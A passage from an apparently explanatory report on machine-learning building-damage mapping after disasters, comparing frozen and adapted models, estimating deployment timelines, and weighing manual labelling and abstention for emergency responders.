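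| Ordinary training | 25 damaged, 25 undamaged | 52.9 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary training | 50 damaged, 50 undamaged | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| PANDA | 50 damaged | 93.3 | 83.5 |

The frozen model found almost none of the 3,752 buildings damaged in the Eaton Fire. Its overall accuracy was still 85.7%, because that share of the buildings was undamaged. An emergency manager who saw only the accuracy figure might have trusted the map.

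With the same number of labels, PANDA clearly beat ordinary training, but on the Palisades Fire with 100 labels, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. PANDA's score on that fire rose to 92.3 with 400 labelled damaged buildings instead of 50. DCPL needed no labels, but its Palisades score had a standard deviation of almost 17 points over three runs, so a team could not rely on a single run.

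Counting only the 50 damaged buildings also understates the work. A person checking random buildings around the Eaton Fire must examine about 350 to find 50 damaged ones, and PANDA does not use the information that the other 300 are undamaged. Looking only where the damage is obvious would be quicker, but Wang and colleagues caution that a model may miss kinds of damage absent from the marked examples.

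### From flight to decision

The timeline in the table is roughly based on the Florida deployment. The assumed times are two hours for flying and stitching (the papers give no figure), six seconds to inspect each of 415 buildings, and two hours for labelling and adaptation together. PANDA processes at least 1.6 million building images in a run, which would take a ResNet-50 a little over an hour at the speed assumed earlier for an A10. That leaves about 50 minutes for labelling.

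| Stage | Remote, frozen | Remote, adapted | On site, frozen | On site, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and stitching | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| Transfer of images | 24 h | 24 h | 0 | 0 |
| Labelling and adaptation | 0 | 2 h | 0 | 2 h |
| Prediction | 0.3 h | 0.3 h | 0.3 h | 0.3 h |
| Inspection | 0.7 h | 0.7 h | 0.7 h | 0.7 h |
| Total | 27 h | 29 h | 3 h | 5 h |

When the computer is far away, adaptation lengthens the wait by only about 7%, so a much faster method would hardly shorten it. Test-time adaptation would add even less. Tent took 2.5 times as long as ordinary prediction on a desktop GPU, and at that ratio the 18 minutes of prediction would become 45.

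A faster connection would help more, but only up to a point. At a steady 20 megabits per second, the 14.1 gigabytes from Hurricane Debby would take about an hour and a half to transfer. Drone teams at other recent disasters delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes a day, and each day's data would take 5 to 41 hours. At the upper end, the drones would collect images faster than the connection could transfer them.

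Manzini and colleagues therefore recommend taking GPUs into the field. This seems practical, since their road model processed about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090. Without the data transfer, the map takes 3 hours, so two hours of adaptation lengthen the wait by two thirds. If adaptation takes 24 hours, as some offline retraining does, the map arrives after 27 hours, and the team loses all the time it saved by bringing the computer. Dymond's warning about slow adaptation is thus more relevant once an operator no longer has to transfer the data.

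The answer changes again if the computer is on the drone itself. On a Raspberry Pi, ViT-Base would need about two and a half minutes to classify one image of each of the 222 buildings from Hurricane Debby, and ELaTTA would add about 20 seconds. Labelling every pixel takes much more computation. The Debby map divides into about 11,800 images of 224 by 224 pixels, and prediction alone would take more than two hours, before any adaptation. Computing can therefore easily become the bottleneck on board. The stitched map also does not exist during the flight, so the drone would have to match single photographs to building outlines, probably with larger position errors.

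### Adapting, labelling or abstaining

For a small area, a team may not need a model. *Satellite imagery analysis for operational damage assessment in Emergency situations* (2018) assumes that mapping one building by hand takes 30 seconds. At that rate, one person could assess 415 buildings in three and a half hours, far less than the day the images spent in transit. The 26,280 buildings around the Eaton Fire would take the same person 219 hours.

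Between these extremes, a team can label a small part of the new images and train a model for that disaster alone. In the 2018 paper, this took about three hours for a new area, including training and processing. Mapping the paper's first training area entirely by hand would have taken a day and a half to two days. Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues used a similar approach with the American Red Cross after a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, and needed less than two hours per satellite scene (*Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, 2023). *HASTE* turns the approach into a web platform that requires no programming.

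This is a strong alternative to unsupervised adaptation because it takes about as long and gives the team some labels for checking the result. PANDA suggests that a model trained on earlier disasters can make those labels more useful, although nobody has yet compared PANDA with these platforms during a real emergency. Unsupervised adaptation makes most sense when nobody is free to label, or as a first attempt while someone is labeling.

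Abstaining takes no extra time, but it leaves work for people. If a model abstained on a fifth of the buildings around the Eaton Fire, checking them by hand would take 44 hours. Abstaining also does little good if the model confidently labels burned houses as undamaged.

Manzini and colleagues found that responders in Florida checked roads that the model marked as damaged but largely ignored those it marked as clear. They therefore tolerated false alarms far better than missed damage. When the model abstains on a building, the map should mark it as one to check, because responders could easily read a blank space as "undamaged". The model should probably also report damage even when its estimated probability is well below 50%.

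The responders also accepted more errors in a map that arrived earlier. A team with a GPU on site could therefore send the frozen model's map after three hours, marked as provisional, and label 100 random buildings in the meantime. At 30 seconds each, the labels take 50 minutes and give a rough error rate, although the team needs more of them if damage is rare. If the adapted model does better on buildings held out of training, the team can send its map two hours after the first.

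Manzini and colleagues note that damage labels made from aerial images can differ from assessments on the ground, and they want to measure how often the two agree before responders rely on the system. An adapted model could match every label and still miss the damage to a house with an intact roof and a flooded ground floor.
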